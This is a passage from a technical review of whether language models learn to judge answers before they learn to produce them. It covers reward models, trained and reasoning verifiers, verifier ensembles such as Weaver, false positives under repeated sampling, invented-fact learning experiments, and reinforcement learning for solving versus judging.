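and r is a reward. The direct method sets r(y) = log π(y) and looks for the policy that makes the observed choices most likely. The two-stage method looks for the reward that makes them most likely. It then finds the policy with the highest expected reward plus entropy, a bonus for keeping the answers varied. Among all possible policies, the best one in this second stage is

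π(y) = exp(r(y)) / (the sum of exp(r(z)) over all answers z).

Suppose that the reward model can represent exactly the functions log π that the generator can represent. Both methods then fit the same set of functions to the same choices, so they arrive at the same function, log π̂. The second stage exponentiates it, which gives exp(log π̂(y)) = π̂(y). These probabilities already add up to one, so reinforcement learning returns the same policy as the direct method.

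For example, suppose a post has three possible summaries, and people prefer A to B three times out of four and B to C two times out of three. The policy that fits these choices gives A, B and C probabilities in the ratio 6:2:1, or 67%, 22% and 11%. A reward model fitted to the same choices assigns rewards that differ by the logarithms of the same ratios, and the second stage produces the same percentages.

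The theorem holds for any number of comparisons, however narrow the range of answers they cover. It assumes perfect optimization and leaves out the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. Swamy and colleagues prove a version that includes the penalty and assumes the generator can represent the best policies.

### A simpler target in the same network

In practice, the two methods gave different results even when Swamy and colleagues matched almost everything else. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. The policy and the reward model started from the same fine-tuned model and learned from the same human preferences, and the reward model had just one extra layer to output a score. Both methods used DPO with the same settings. In the two-stage method, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and DPO trained it on the two that the reward model ranked highest and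 lowest. This method's win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, was 10 to 12 percentage points higher than the other's. It also improved a policy that had already learned from the preferences directly.

Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations for the advantage. It remained when both methods took the same number of training steps, so extra training didn't account for it. Nearly tripling the number of posts brought almost no improvement, though more summaries should have helped if they simply made optimization easier. The reward model still improved on the directly trained policy when all the preference data came from a single model, so the advantage didn't depend on varied data.

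Their hypothesis starts from the fact that networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones, even when they could represent either. If a simple rule separates good summaries from bad ones but writing good summaries is complicated, the reward model can learn the rule from a limited number of comparisons. Reinforcement learning then only has to search the policies that are best for some simple reward. The direct method searches all policies, including many that fit the comparisons but aren't best for any simple reward. The theorem still holds when the two sets of functions match, but in practice training favours different parts of them.

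If judging summaries is simple, a small reward model should be enough. Swamy and colleagues used reward models to pick the best of several summaries and found that one much smaller than the policy worked about as well as one of the same size. A much larger one gave no noticeable improvement. Noise in the human preferences could also explain these results by limiting reward models of every size, so they don't settle how simple the rule for judging summaries is.

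Two further experiments removed the supposed difference in difficulty between judging a summary and writing one. In the first, the models wrote two-word summaries, which took hardly any planning. GPT-4o supplied the preferences, and the two-stage method improved on the directly trained policy by only about 1%. In the second, the reward was ROUGE-L, which roughly counts how many words of a summary appear in the same order in a human-written reference. To compute this reward, a model would have to know the reference for every post, and it could then just write that reference out. The two-stage method gave no improvement.

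The hypothesis predicted both results, though each has another possible explanation. Two-word summaries may leave little room for any method to improve. The ROUGE-L score did have room to improve, since another pass of direct training raised it slightly. But a reward model can't know the reference summary for a post it hasn't seen, so its scores were probably poor, and a poor reward model wouldn't help under most of the rival explanations either. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against this hypothesis than against the others.

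Swamy and colleagues also varied the amount of preference data. Their hypothesis implies that the advantage should disappear with unlimited data, because enough comparisons would fully determine the best policy. The advantage stayed roughly constant as they trained on smaller and smaller fractions of the data, and they take this to mean that even the full set was far from enough. Cobbe and colleagues, by contrast, had found that verification lost its advantage on small datasets. The generators' data may explain the difference. Cobbe and colleagues' baseline learned from complete human solutions, which show what to write, while both of Swamy and colleagues' methods learned from comparisons. How soon a model learns to judge solutions, relative to producing them, may therefore depend on whether its data consists of example solutions or judgments of solutions.

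### Rewards for whole answers and for single tokens

Swamy and colleagues use a maze to illustrate why judging a solution can be easier to learn than producing one. A reward model can be trained on only some of the routes that reach the exit without crossing a wall, marked as better than anything else, because the rule for judging a finished route is the same throughout the maze. A policy needs examples that show which way to go from every cell, so in a maze of 400 cells it has to learn up to 400 separate choices.

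The advantage depends on judging complete routes. A reward that scores each step has to compare directions in the middle of the maze, and for that it needs to know where each one leads. Swamy and colleagues make the same point about text. For a partial answer s and a next token a, the value that corresponds to the best policy in the two-stage method is

Q(s, a) = log(the sum of exp(r(y)) over all answers y that begin with s followed by a).

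Suppose that summaries A and C in the earlier example begin with the same word and B begins with a different one. A and C have weights 6 and 1, so their shared first word has value log 7. B has weight 2, so its first word has value log 2. The policy therefore starts with the shared word 7 times out of 9. Adding up the weights is easy for three summaries, but a real model has far too many possible continuations to list, so turning rewards for whole answers into token values takes reinforcement learning. Converting between token values and a policy takes only an exponential or a logarithm. A model that learns the token values exactly has therefore learned the policy too, in line with Feng and Zhong's results on exact values.

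The token-level verifier of Cobbe and colleagues had the less demanding task of predicting, after every token, whether the generator's own solution would turn out to be correct. It therefore estimated the generator's chance of success instead of the best possible policy's. It learned more slowly than a verifier that judged only complete solutions, but it ended up better and overfitted less. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, brought the verifier for complete solutions to a similar level. In one example, the token-level verifier's predictions are uncertain at first and become more confident as the solution proceeds. The verifier thus learned a value function for partial solutions from correctness labels on complete ones, given 100 samples per problem from a generator that was sometimes right.

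Swamy and colleagues also found that reward models built from a policy's token probabilities predicted held-out preferences less accurately than ones that scored the whole answer. They attributed this to the first kind having something harder to learn. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, challenged that explanation with a task where finding a solution is much harder than checking one. They gave the small model Pythia-1B descriptions of graphs, each with two orderings of the graph's points, only one of which was a Hamiltonian cycle (a round trip along the graph's edges that visits every point once). They trained the model so that its own probabilities ranked the cycle higher. On new graphs it ranked 99.3% of pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for a reward model with a separate scoring layer. But when asked to write a Hamiltonian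 cycle, it never succeeded, even on the graphs it had trained on.

This is possible because the reward in such a model is proportional to log(π(y)/π₀(y)), where π₀ is the model before training. Suppose training raises the probability of a correct cycle from 10^−20 to 10^−19 and leaves the probabilities of wrong orderings unchanged. The correct cycle then has the higher reward, but the model would still need about 10^19 attempts to produce it. Razin and colleagues prove in general that a model can rank every correct answer above every wrong one while its chance of producing a correct one grows by no more than a constant factor.

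Razin and colleagues argue that the weaker reward models depend too much on particular words. In one test, both kinds of model learned to prefer replies that agreed with a statement over ones that disagreed. When the replies were reworded, the models with a scoring layer still ranked all of them correctly, while the models that used token probabilities got about 98% wrong. This result weakens one piece of evidence for Swamy and colleagues' hypothesis, but not their argument about exact token values, since ranking finished answers requires much less. It is also the clearest example of a single network that learned to judge replies from data that didn't teach it to produce them. However, the models were trained only to rank replies correctly.

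### Verifiers that reason before they score

The verifiers described so far compute a score directly. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) instead trained a language model to answer "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. This change alone made little difference. Performance improved when they trained the model to write out a check of the solution before answering and averaged the scores from 32 such checks.

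One of their examples concerns Tim, who replaces a $60 cable package with streaming services. Netflix costs $10, and Hulu and Disney Plus normally cost $10 each, with 20% off for taking both. A proposed solution prices the pair at $8, giving a saving of $42. The pair actually costs $16 because the $10 price applies to each service, so Tim saves $34. A conventional verifier gave the wrong solution a score of 0.999. The reasoning verifier calculated the price of the pair and gave the solution a score of 0.0015.

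Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote both the solutions and the checks used for training. For each check, Zhang and colleagues gave it another solution with the correct final answer to compare against, and they kept only the checks with the right verdict. They used these to train Gemma models with up to 9 billion parameters. Using the largest one to choose among Gemini's solutions raised accuracy on GSM8K from 73% to 93.4%. Although trained only on school word problems, this verifier also raised accuracy on harder problems, from 28% to 44.6% on competition problems and from 37.9% to 53.5% on university-level abstract algebra. A conventional verifier reached 50% on the algebra.

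Zhang and colleagues also tested whether learning to generate solutions helps a model verify them, and vice versa. Verifiers became more accurate when they were also trained to imitate correct solutions, although too many of these made them worse. Adding written checks to a generator's training made it more likely that at least one of its samples was correct. Cobbe and colleagues had already found that verifiers improved when they were also trained to predict the text of solutions. Some of what a model learns from training to produce solutions therefore seems to help it judge them, which makes it harder to treat the two as separate skills acquired one after the other.

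### Combining weak verifiers

Combining several verifiers may work better than relying on one unreliable verifier, provided that the more reliable ones are given more weight. Weaver, the method in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, combines 33 reward models and prompted judges. Their success at picking a correct answer can differ by up to 37.5 percentage points on the same task, so weighting them equally underuses the better ones. Estimating their reliability normally requires many labelled answers, but Weaver estimates it mostly from how often they agree.

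A simplified case shows how a verifier's accuracy can be calculated from agreement rates, without checking any answers. Suppose half of the candidates are correct, and three verifiers are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, equally often on correct and wrong candidates. If their errors are independent, the first and second agree 74% of the time, the first and third 66%, and the second and third 62%. A verifier with accuracy q has a margin over guessing of 2q − 1. For each pair, the product of the two margins equals twice the agreement rate minus one, which gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives 0.64, the square of the first verifier's margin. Its margin is therefore 0.8 and its accuracy is 90%.

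Weaver turns every score into a yes or no, discards the weakest verifiers, and then solves a larger version of these equations. It still needs labels for about 1% of the questions to estimate how many candidates are correct. *FUSE* (2026) proposes a way to combine verifiers without labelled data.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B write 100 answers to each question in four tests. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each method chose a correct answer. The last row shows how often at least one of the 100 answers was correct.

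| Method | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU College | MMLU Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 78.0 | 42.9 | 82.6 | 69.9 | 68.4 |
| Self-verification | 78.1 | 43.1 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 68.2 |
| Equal weight to ten leading reward models | 75.4 | 41.3 | 88.1 | 71.4 | 69.1 |
| Majority vote | 83.0 | 47.4 | 84.1 | 74.4 | 72.2 |
| Weaver | 93.4 | 72.1 | 94.9 | 90.2 | 87.7 |
| At least one correct | 98.6 | 81.0 | 96.0 | 92.0 | 91.9 |

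The paper reports an average of 66.9% for self-verification, but the four scores it reports for the method average 68.2%. Either way, self-verification was no more accurate than taking the first answer. Weaver came close to perfect selection and slightly exceeded the 86.7% that OpenAI's o3-mini scored with one attempt per question.

Weaver depends on its verifiers making independent mistakes. If several accept the same wrong answers, their agreement makes them look more accurate than they are. In October 2026, Iyengar tested the released Weaver scores on related data. Picking the highest-scoring answer was right 86% to 93% of the time on MATH-500, but only about 43% of the time on a broader set of GPQA science questions. On those science questions, a single verdict from a randomly chosen judge did better, at 46% to 49%. This doesn't refute the 72.1% reported on GPQA Diamond, which is a different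 set, but it shows that the method can fail on science questions. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also describe fitting separate weights to easy and hard questions, sorted by the observed share of correct answers. Calculating that share requires an answer key, so any improvement from this step wouldn't carry over to ordinary use.

A model with only 400 million parameters, trained to predict Weaver's combined score, kept about 98% of Weaver's performance on held-out GPQA Diamond questions. This fits the idea that a simple function can do much of the judging, at least on questions similar to those in training.

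### Repeated sampling and false positives

False positives can make extra attempts harmful, as well as limiting what resampling can achieve. Stroebl and colleagues showed this with unit tests. These aren't trained models, but their false positives can be measured cleanly because a second, more thorough set of tests can reveal which accepted programs are wrong. In one HumanEval task, a function should return only the positive numbers in a list. One model's program also converted decimals to whole numbers. It passed the original tests, which contained only whole numbers, but failed the extended ones.

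Stroebl and colleagues drew up to 200 programs per task and stopped at the first that passed. They gave a correct program a score of 1 and a wrong program that passed a penalty, then calculated how many attempts gave the best result. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama models they examined, even though they didn't penalize computation. With a high enough penalty, the best number of attempts was zero.

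More attempts did harm because tasks differ in difficulty. Easy problems tend to get an accepted answer within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard problems. Correct answers to those are rare, so a larger share of the accepted answers are wrong. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), human experts rechecked answers that a verifier had accepted. The share of wrong answers was higher for problems that had needed more attempts, and language-model judges underestimated that share.

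This matters for training as well as selection, because developers often train models on the answers a verifier accepts. The training examples are then least reliable on hard problems, where the model has the most to learn.

Iyengar presents his results as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, but the two studies measured different shares. Stroebl and colleagues' main comparison measured the share of accepted programs that were wrong, which was higher for weaker models. Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that were accepted, and found that HumanEval's original tests accepted 1.5% of those by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. Both results can hold because a strong model's mistakes are harder to catch but it makes far fewer of them. Suppose the strong model is right 90% of the time and the weak one 10%. Of 100 programs by the strong model, about 3 would be wrong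 but accepted, or 3% of its accepted programs. Of 100 by the weak model, only 1.35 would be wrong but accepted, but that is 12% of its accepted programs.

Trained verifiers have an advantage over tests here because developers can change the score an answer needs to pass. With a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted more wrong answers from a 70B Llama model than from the 8B version. When Iyengar adjusted the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, that number fell to 9. A developer who changes the generator should therefore measure the verifier's errors again.

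Asking for more verdicts is less dependable. Iyengar compared a single verdict from one of eight judges with a majority of nine. On GPQA, the majority vote raised the share of questions answered correctly by up to 4.8 points. On MATH-500 it changed almost nothing, because the judges tended to accept the same wrong answers. Filtering can also hurt when there is no second candidate to fall back on. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems, an agent that made one attempt solved 32.5% of them, but only 25.1% after a verifier discarded attempts it scored below 0.5.

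*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) gives bounds on how much data two kinds of verifier need. The first learns from randomly drawn solutions, each labelled with its first faulty step, and becomes accurate on solutions drawn the same way. The second must never accept a faulty solution, whatever its source. It learns from correct solutions supplied by a trusted reasoner, and the proof assumes a finite set of possible reasoning steps. A search for high-scoring solutions needs a verifier closer to the second kind, because the search will find solutions unlike those in the training data.

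### Where the labels came from

In all these experiments, someone defined judging and supplied examples of it, as marks, preferences or written checks. Even Weaver, which needs few labels of its own, relies on reward models that other developers had trained to score answers. A model in pretraining has no separate target for judging, and learns to predict verdicts only where they occur in the text, such as when a teacher comments on a student's solution.

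Training a model with labels can make it a much better verifier than prompting alone does. Gemini 1.0 Pro, prompted to check solutions step by step, was a worse verifier than the smaller Gemma models that Zhang and colleagues had trained for the task. A network may therefore be able to learn to judge from modest data but not do so until its training requires it.

The usual procedure also requires training the generator before the verifier. In the work by Cobbe and colleagues, the verifier learned from the generator's samples, some of which had to be correct. Experiments of this design can compare how much data each ability needs, but they can't detect whether a model learns to judge solutions before it can produce good ones.

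## Following both abilities while a model learns facts

To find out which ability comes first, researchers have to test both repeatedly while a model learns something new to it. Davidson and colleagues did this in May 2026 with invented facts, testing eight models after every pass through the training data. They then tracked both abilities as training moved on to other material and as the facts changed.

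### Facts that no model had seen

Nobody knows how often a given real fact appeared in a language model's training data, because even public datasets are too large to count every mention. So if a model recognises a fact but can't state it, researchers can't tell how much exposure produced that result. Experimenters can avoid this problem by inventing facts and controlling every appearance of them in the training data.

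The invented facts cover six categories (politics, medicine, religion, science, society and societal bias), with 25 facts in each. One fact is that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. Each fact came with ten paraphrased sentences, for a total of 1,500. Davidson and colleagues used these sentences to fine-tune a smaller and a larger model from each of four families: Gemma 3 (4 and 12 billion parameters), Qwen 3 (4 and 14 billion), Phi-4 (3.8 and 14 billion) and Llama 3.2 (3 and 11 billion).

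Training used only plain statements of the facts. The tests took three forms that the models never saw in training:

- producing the answer to "What is the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari disease?";
- accepting Hoibalbali as the answer to that question;
- rejecting a wrong pairing, such as Hoibalbali as the cure for malaria.

The models reasoned in writing before they answered. Each judging question came in two versions, one asking whether the answer was correct and the other whether it was incorrect, so a model couldn't score well just by agreeing. The judging score was balanced accuracy.

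### Learning, forgetting and updating

In all eight models, judging improved before production. For part of the training, a model could judge well above chance while it produced almost none of the answers. This order held in nearly every category of fact. With more training, production usually caught up, and it did so sooner in the larger models, but in the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4 it never did.

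The training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training sentences, could fall steadily while the gap between judging facts and stating them opened, peaked and closed. A developer who watched only the loss wouldn't know that the model had reached a stage where it could recognise facts but not state them.

Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers often solve a problem themselves and compare their answer with the candidate. A model that can judge "Hoibalbali" correctly before it can produce the name can't be using this method. It might still recall the disease from the cure, because the judging question supplies both names.

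Next, Davidson and colleagues trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia, starting at four points from 0 to 12 passes after the models had learned the invented facts. Production of the invented facts collapsed. Judging declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher score, especially in larger models and in those that had trained on the invented facts for longer. This time the loss on the original sentences followed production, but it kept rising after judging had stabilised. A finished model that recognises a fact it can't state may therefore have learned it only partly, or may have learned it fully and then lost the ability to produce it.

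In the last phase, Davidson and colleagues rewrote all the sentences about a fact to give a new answer. After training on these sentences, the models produced only the new answer but accepted both the new and the old ones. The researchers call this a "multi-verse" state. None of the training sentences included the information that the old answer was now wrong, and real-world news often omits this too.

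### The same pattern in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3

Davidson and colleagues couldn't control what commercial models had trained on, so they used news coverage as a rough substitute for exposure. They asked OpenAI's GPT 5.4 models and Google's Gemini 3 models about three kinds of events from 2002 to 2024.

| Fact | Expected coverage | How they made wrong candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Closing value of the S&P 500 share index | High | Changed the value within a range of ±2% |
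| Final score of a professional basketball game | Medium | Changed the scores by 1 to 10 points |
| Winning numbers in the Mega Millions lottery | Low | Changed two of the five numbers by 1 to 20 |

The results fell into three regimes. With very little coverage, models could neither produce nor judge the facts. With more, they could judge facts they often couldn't produce, and with a lot, they did both well. Older events tended to fall into the first two regimes and recent ones into the third. The share index reached the third regime earliest, while the lottery numbers did not fully reach it for any year.

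Basketball games from around 2013 were in the middle regime. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about the score of one of these games, and Alice is right. Asking GPT 5.4 for the score would settle the disagreement no better than a coin flip, but they can also ask it to judge each of their scores. Davidson and colleagues calculate that it accepts only Alice's score in 70% of cases, only Bob's in 2.4%, both in 10% and neither in 17.6%. They multiply the model's rates of accepting right scores (80%) and rejecting wrong ones (88%), which assumes that the two verdicts are independent. Without that assumption, the model could accept only Alice's score in anywhere from 68% to 80% of cases.

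The next table gives the averages over the three kinds of events, in percent, with the models set to low reasoning effort.

| Model | Answers produced correctly | Correct candidates accepted | Wrong candidates rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45 | 82 | 64 | 73 |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 30 | 71 | 54 | 63 |
| GPT 5.4 Nano | 0 | 49 | 29 | 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65 | 82 | 83 | 83 |
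| Gemini 3 Flash | 62 | 89 | 75 | 82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36 | 78 | 56 | 67 |

In both model families, judging scores, measured from the 50% that guessing would achieve, fell as models got smaller, and so did production scores. Davidson and colleagues conclude that distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one, widens judging's lead over production. The raw difference in the GPT family grows from 28 to 33 to 39 points, but Nano, the model with the 39-point difference, produced no correct answers and judged worse than guessing would.

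Refusals also account for part of the lead. The GPT 5.4 models and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined to answer some of the production questions, particularly those about the lottery, but no model declined to judge. A cautious model may therefore be better at producing answers than it looks. Refusals can't explain the whole pattern, though, because Gemini 3 Flash never refused and still went through the three regimes.

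A fourth dataset, the weekly Billboard chart of popular songs, tested whether facts that keep changing cause the same trouble as the rewritten ones. The models had to reject a wrong song for a given week and position. They rejected it less often when it had held that position in a nearby week than when it was a random song from the top ten. The odds of a correct rejection were about 42% lower for GPT 5.4 and 37% lower for Gemini 3 Flash, and the difference was largest for songs from the week just before or after.

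This is an imperfect match for the updating experiment, because a new chart doesn't make the previous one false. Gemini 3 Flash was also misled about as much by the following weeks as by the preceding ones, which looks more like mixing up similar facts than holding on to an outdated one. GPT 5.4 was misled more by preceding weeks, which fits the updating explanation.

### Knowledge of the fact or familiarity with the pairing

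A model might accept "Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari" because it has learned the claim, or merely because the two names appeared together in its training text. Psychologists draw a related distinction between recognition and recall. *Memory GAPS* (2024) applies to language models a design by Endel Tulving that uses the same cue words to test both. In the recognition test, a person says whether the cue was on a list they studied, which requires only a sense of familiarity. In the recall test, they identify the word on the list that goes with the cue. Tulving interpreted his results as showing that the two processes are continuous, while other psychologists have proposed partly separate mechanisms.

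Orhan (2023), in *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models*, found the same order as Davidson and colleagues without asking the models for explicit judgments. He fine-tuned 19 models on 600 sentences from recent blog posts. He counted a sentence as recognised if the model gave it a higher probability than a sentence it hadn't studied, and as recalled if the model could produce the second half when given the first. One exposure was generally enough for almost perfect recognition, even when the two sentences differed by a single synonym, such as "duty" for "obligation". Recall took most models three exposures. When one of the models was then trained on news articles, its recall dropped steeply within about ten updates, but it mostly kept its ability to recognise the sentences.

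Both of Orhan's tests use the same probabilities, but a name must be much more probable to pass the recall test. A little training can make "Hoibalbali" more likely than unfamiliar names but still too unlikely for the model to write. Similarly, Razin and colleagues' model ranked Hamiltonian cycles correctly but could never write one. A model could therefore learn to judge first without learning any separate means of evaluation.

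The updating result fits this account. When a model writes an answer, it gives the one it associates more strongly with the question, but when it judges the two answers separately, both associations may be strong enough for it to accept them. A disease can have two cures, though, so a model that has read about each at different times has some reason to accept both. The result would be clearer evidence that the model accepts answers merely because they are familiar if each question had only one correct answer.

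The wrong candidates in the experiment with invented facts leave the same question open. Each paired an invented name with something real, such as malaria, that the models already knew a good deal about. A model could do well by accepting any pair in which both names came from the new training data and rejecting the rest. A stricter test would teach a model several invented cures and diseases, then create wrong candidates by swapping names between the pairs, so that every name was equally familiar and only the connection was wrong.

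The basketball test is stricter in this way because the wrong score is for the same game and differs by only a few points. A model that has learned only that the win was narrow could still reject a score with a large margin. A model can also base its verdict on a guess about the test. When asked about a lottery draw from August 2002, Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned in one response that statements in such prompts often match the historical record, so this one was probably right. In another, it reasoned that such specific numbers were probably made up to test it.

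*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that recognition can depend on a specific connection. The study tested 13 finished models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A direct question follows the order of the source text and asks where Oasis first played, while a reverse question asks which band first played at the Boardwalk. Without reasoning first, GPT-5 correctly answered 83% of direct questions but only 74% of reverse ones about facts it could reproduce in their original context. With multiple choice, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any model, and they were easier for nine. The wrong options were similar in type and theme to the right one, so familiar names alone wouldn't have been enough to choose correctly.

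Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have learned the connection in both directions, and compare the result to the way people often expect to recognise an answer they can't recall. But a connection in one direction would be enough to explain the result. When "Oasis" is among the options, the model can start from the band and recall the club, which is the direction it learned. A candidate answer can therefore make judging easier by giving the model a better cue for recall.

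Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that reasoning models had stored but couldn't otherwise recall reliably. Davidson and colleagues found that more reasoning hardly changed production. With more reasoning, GPT 5.4 Mini accepted 91% of correct candidates, up from 71%, but rejected only 43% of wrong ones, down from 54%. Calderon and colleagues compared no reasoning with the default amount, while Davidson and colleagues compared low with medium effort. The facts they tested also differed, and thinking of related topics may help a model recall a band's name more than a lottery number.

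A model's early ability to judge facts is therefore best understood as recognition of a stored connection. That could be enough for choosing among possible answers to a factual question, but it would be much less useful for judging a new proof or plan, because the model has no stored copy to recognise.

### Why Natural Questions showed no gap

Song and colleagues found almost no gain when models filtered their own answers to trivia questions from Natural Questions. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the models had seen these facts often enough for the two abilities to converge. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the models' accuracy, which was only 6% to 46%. It could still be true if nearly every fact was either very familiar to a model or almost unknown to it.

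A better explanation is that the two studies measured different things. Davidson and colleagues gave the models the correct answer to judge, whereas Song and colleagues' models judged only answers they had written themselves. If a model writes the correct answer to a question once in 1,000 attempts, and judges candidates as well as GPT 5.4 judged the basketball scores, filtering its answers raises their accuracy only from 0.1% to about 0.7%. The gain is small because the model can recognise the correct answer but rarely writes it. A search over its own candidates would have the same problem at this stage unless the correct answer came from somewhere else, such as a document or a user.

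This can't be the whole explanation, because the models sometimes answered correctly. On a question they got right half the time, the same rates of acceptance would raise accuracy from 50% to 87%. Either few of the trivia questions were like this, or the models were much worse at rejecting their own wrong answers than GPT 5.4 was at rejecting altered scores. The second is likely, since a model already assigns a high probability to the wrong answers it produces, and Jin and colleagues found that models accept their own errors more readily than others' errors. Davidson and colleagues didn't try best-of-N or similar methods, but they could test this by having each model judge its own samples after each pass through the invented facts.

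### What the models could already do

Davidson and colleagues chose eight models that had already been through instruction tuning, so that poor question-answering wouldn't distort the results. Because these models could already answer questions and judge statements, the experiment shows when a new fact becomes available to two existing skills. Finding out whether a model learns to judge before it learns to answer would require following both skills from the start of pretraining.

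Orhan's work covers a small part of this. He repeated his tests on a 6-billion-parameter model he had trained from scratch on only 143 million tokens, or 0.04% of the original model's training data, and recognition again came before recall. But because he compared probabilities, the result doesn't show that a model so early in training could have stated a judgement.

The invented facts were also simpler than most of what models learn. Each took a single step to recall and appeared in short sentences that stated it outright. Davidson and colleagues expect judging to lead producing by at least as much with ordinary text, where facts are sparser and less explicit, but they haven't tested this. They also left out facts that a model must combine with others, where judging a candidate answer may require the same chain of reasoning as producing one.

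## What reinforcement learning does to each ability

Reinforcement learning can change a model's underlying ability to produce answers and to judge them, and it is now a standard way to improve mathematical reasoning and programming. Most of this training rewards a model for producing correct answers and never for judging them, so researchers can use it to test whether getting better at answering also makes a model better at judging.

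### Rewards for correct answers

Developers choose problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and the program gives a solution 1 if its final answer matches the answer key and 0 otherwise. Training makes solutions that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. Suppose two of eight solutions are correct. The average is 0.25, so the correct ones are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. Dividing by the standard deviation, 0.43, gives weights of +1.73 and −0.58, and every token in a solution gets that solution's weight. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the weights are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

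Because the program does the judging, a model can improve this way without being able to judge solutions itself. It may check its work as it goes, and training will reinforce checks that lead to right answers. But it loses no reward if it would accept any finished solution, or if it reaches the right answer through two mistakes that cancel out.

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed the small open model OLMo-2-1B through 13 checkpoints of reinforcement learning on GSM8K. Its first-attempt accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. The share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, so it could already solve nearly all of them at the start. Bangera and Gupta also planted mistakes in the reasoning and trained probes on the model's activations. The probes could distinguish early checkpoints from late ones at the final-answer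 token, but did little better than chance at the reasoning steps. They found no sign that training had changed how the model handles the reasoning steps, although there may have been little change to detect, since accuracy rose by only about three points.

### Training only to solve or only to judge

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained two copies of each of three instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, one only to solve problems and the other only to judge its own solutions. They trained each copy for 1,000 steps, using about 17,000 mathematics problems.

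In judge training, the current model first attempted a batch of problems, and a program graded its answers against an answer key. Chen and colleagues dropped the problems that the model never got right and picked equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions from the rest, spread over many problems. The model then had to say whether each solution was correct. It earned a reward only when its verdict matched the program's grade, not for solving problems.

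The table shows accuracy in percent. The models judged solutions written by another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The solving scores are averages over six mathematics tests.

| Model | Judging, before training | Judging, trained to solve | Judging, trained to judge | Solving, trained to solve | Solving, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 | 20.2 | 21.7 |
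| 3B | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 | 28.5 | 29.5 |
| 7B | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 | 38.9 | 38.4 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve doesn't improve judging, whereas learning to judge does improve solving. The first claim fits their two smaller models. They also tracked the 1.5B model during solve training and found that it got no better at judging its own solutions as its solving improved. The claim fits the 7B model poorly, because solve training raised its judging by 4.4 points, almost as much as the 5.0 points from judge training. Larger models may transfer more, but three models aren't enough to establish a trend. The judging scores are also plain accuracies rather than balanced ones, so a judge that accepted every solution would score the percentage that were correct.

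In a more practical test, Chen and colleagues checked whether the 1.5B model's verdicts improved its choice among its own answers. The model answered each problem many times, and they combined a majority vote with its verdicts on the candidates. For the judge-trained copy, adding the verdicts raised accuracy on three of four tests, by 1.2 to 3.4 points, and left the fourth unchanged. The largest gain is one extra problem out of 30. The solve-trained copy had not become a usable evaluator after a thousand training steps, since adding its verdicts lowered accuracy on two tests, by 1.2 and 2.2 points, and made almost no difference on the others.

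The judge-trained and solve-trained copies solved problems about equally well on average, but the judge-trained copies wrote much less. The 7B model used 1,152 tokens per problem after judge training and 4,458 after solve training. Accuracy differed more on individual benchmarks. On MATH-500, the 7B model scored 74.7% after judge training and 70.9% after solve training. On the 2025 AIME, a harder competition, it scored 11.7% after judge training and 18.1% after solve training.

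Matching the solve-trained copies may not have been difficult. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) measured 73.5% on MATH-500 for the same 7B model without further training, which is higher than the solve-trained copy's score and only about a point below the judge-trained copy's. The comparison is rough because the two studies may have prompted the model differently, but it suggests neither kind of training improved the 7B model much on this test.

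### Why learning to judge might improve solving

The simplest explanation is that the judge solves the problem first, as Zhou and colleagues' verifiers often did. In Chen and colleagues' notation, the judge receives the problem and the model's final prediction, apparently without the reasoning behind it, so it has few other ways to check the answer.

A reward for correct verdicts is then an indirect reward for correct solutions. Let q be the probability that the judge solves the problem correctly, and m the probability that, when it fails, its wrong answer matches a wrong candidate. With half of the candidates correct,

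accuracy of verdicts = q + (1 − q)(1 − m)/2.

A judge that solves the problem correctly always gives the right verdict. A judge that fails to solve it still rejects wrong candidates, unless they contain the same wrong answer. If half the candidates are correct and the judge's wrong answer matches a wrong candidate's 30% of the time (m = 0.3), raising the judge's chance of solving the problem (q) from 40% to 50% raises verdict accuracy from 61% to 67.5%. Rewarding correct verdicts therefore favours better solving, but the signal is noisier than a direct reward for solving because a judge with a wrong answer can still be rewarded for rejecting a different wrong answer.

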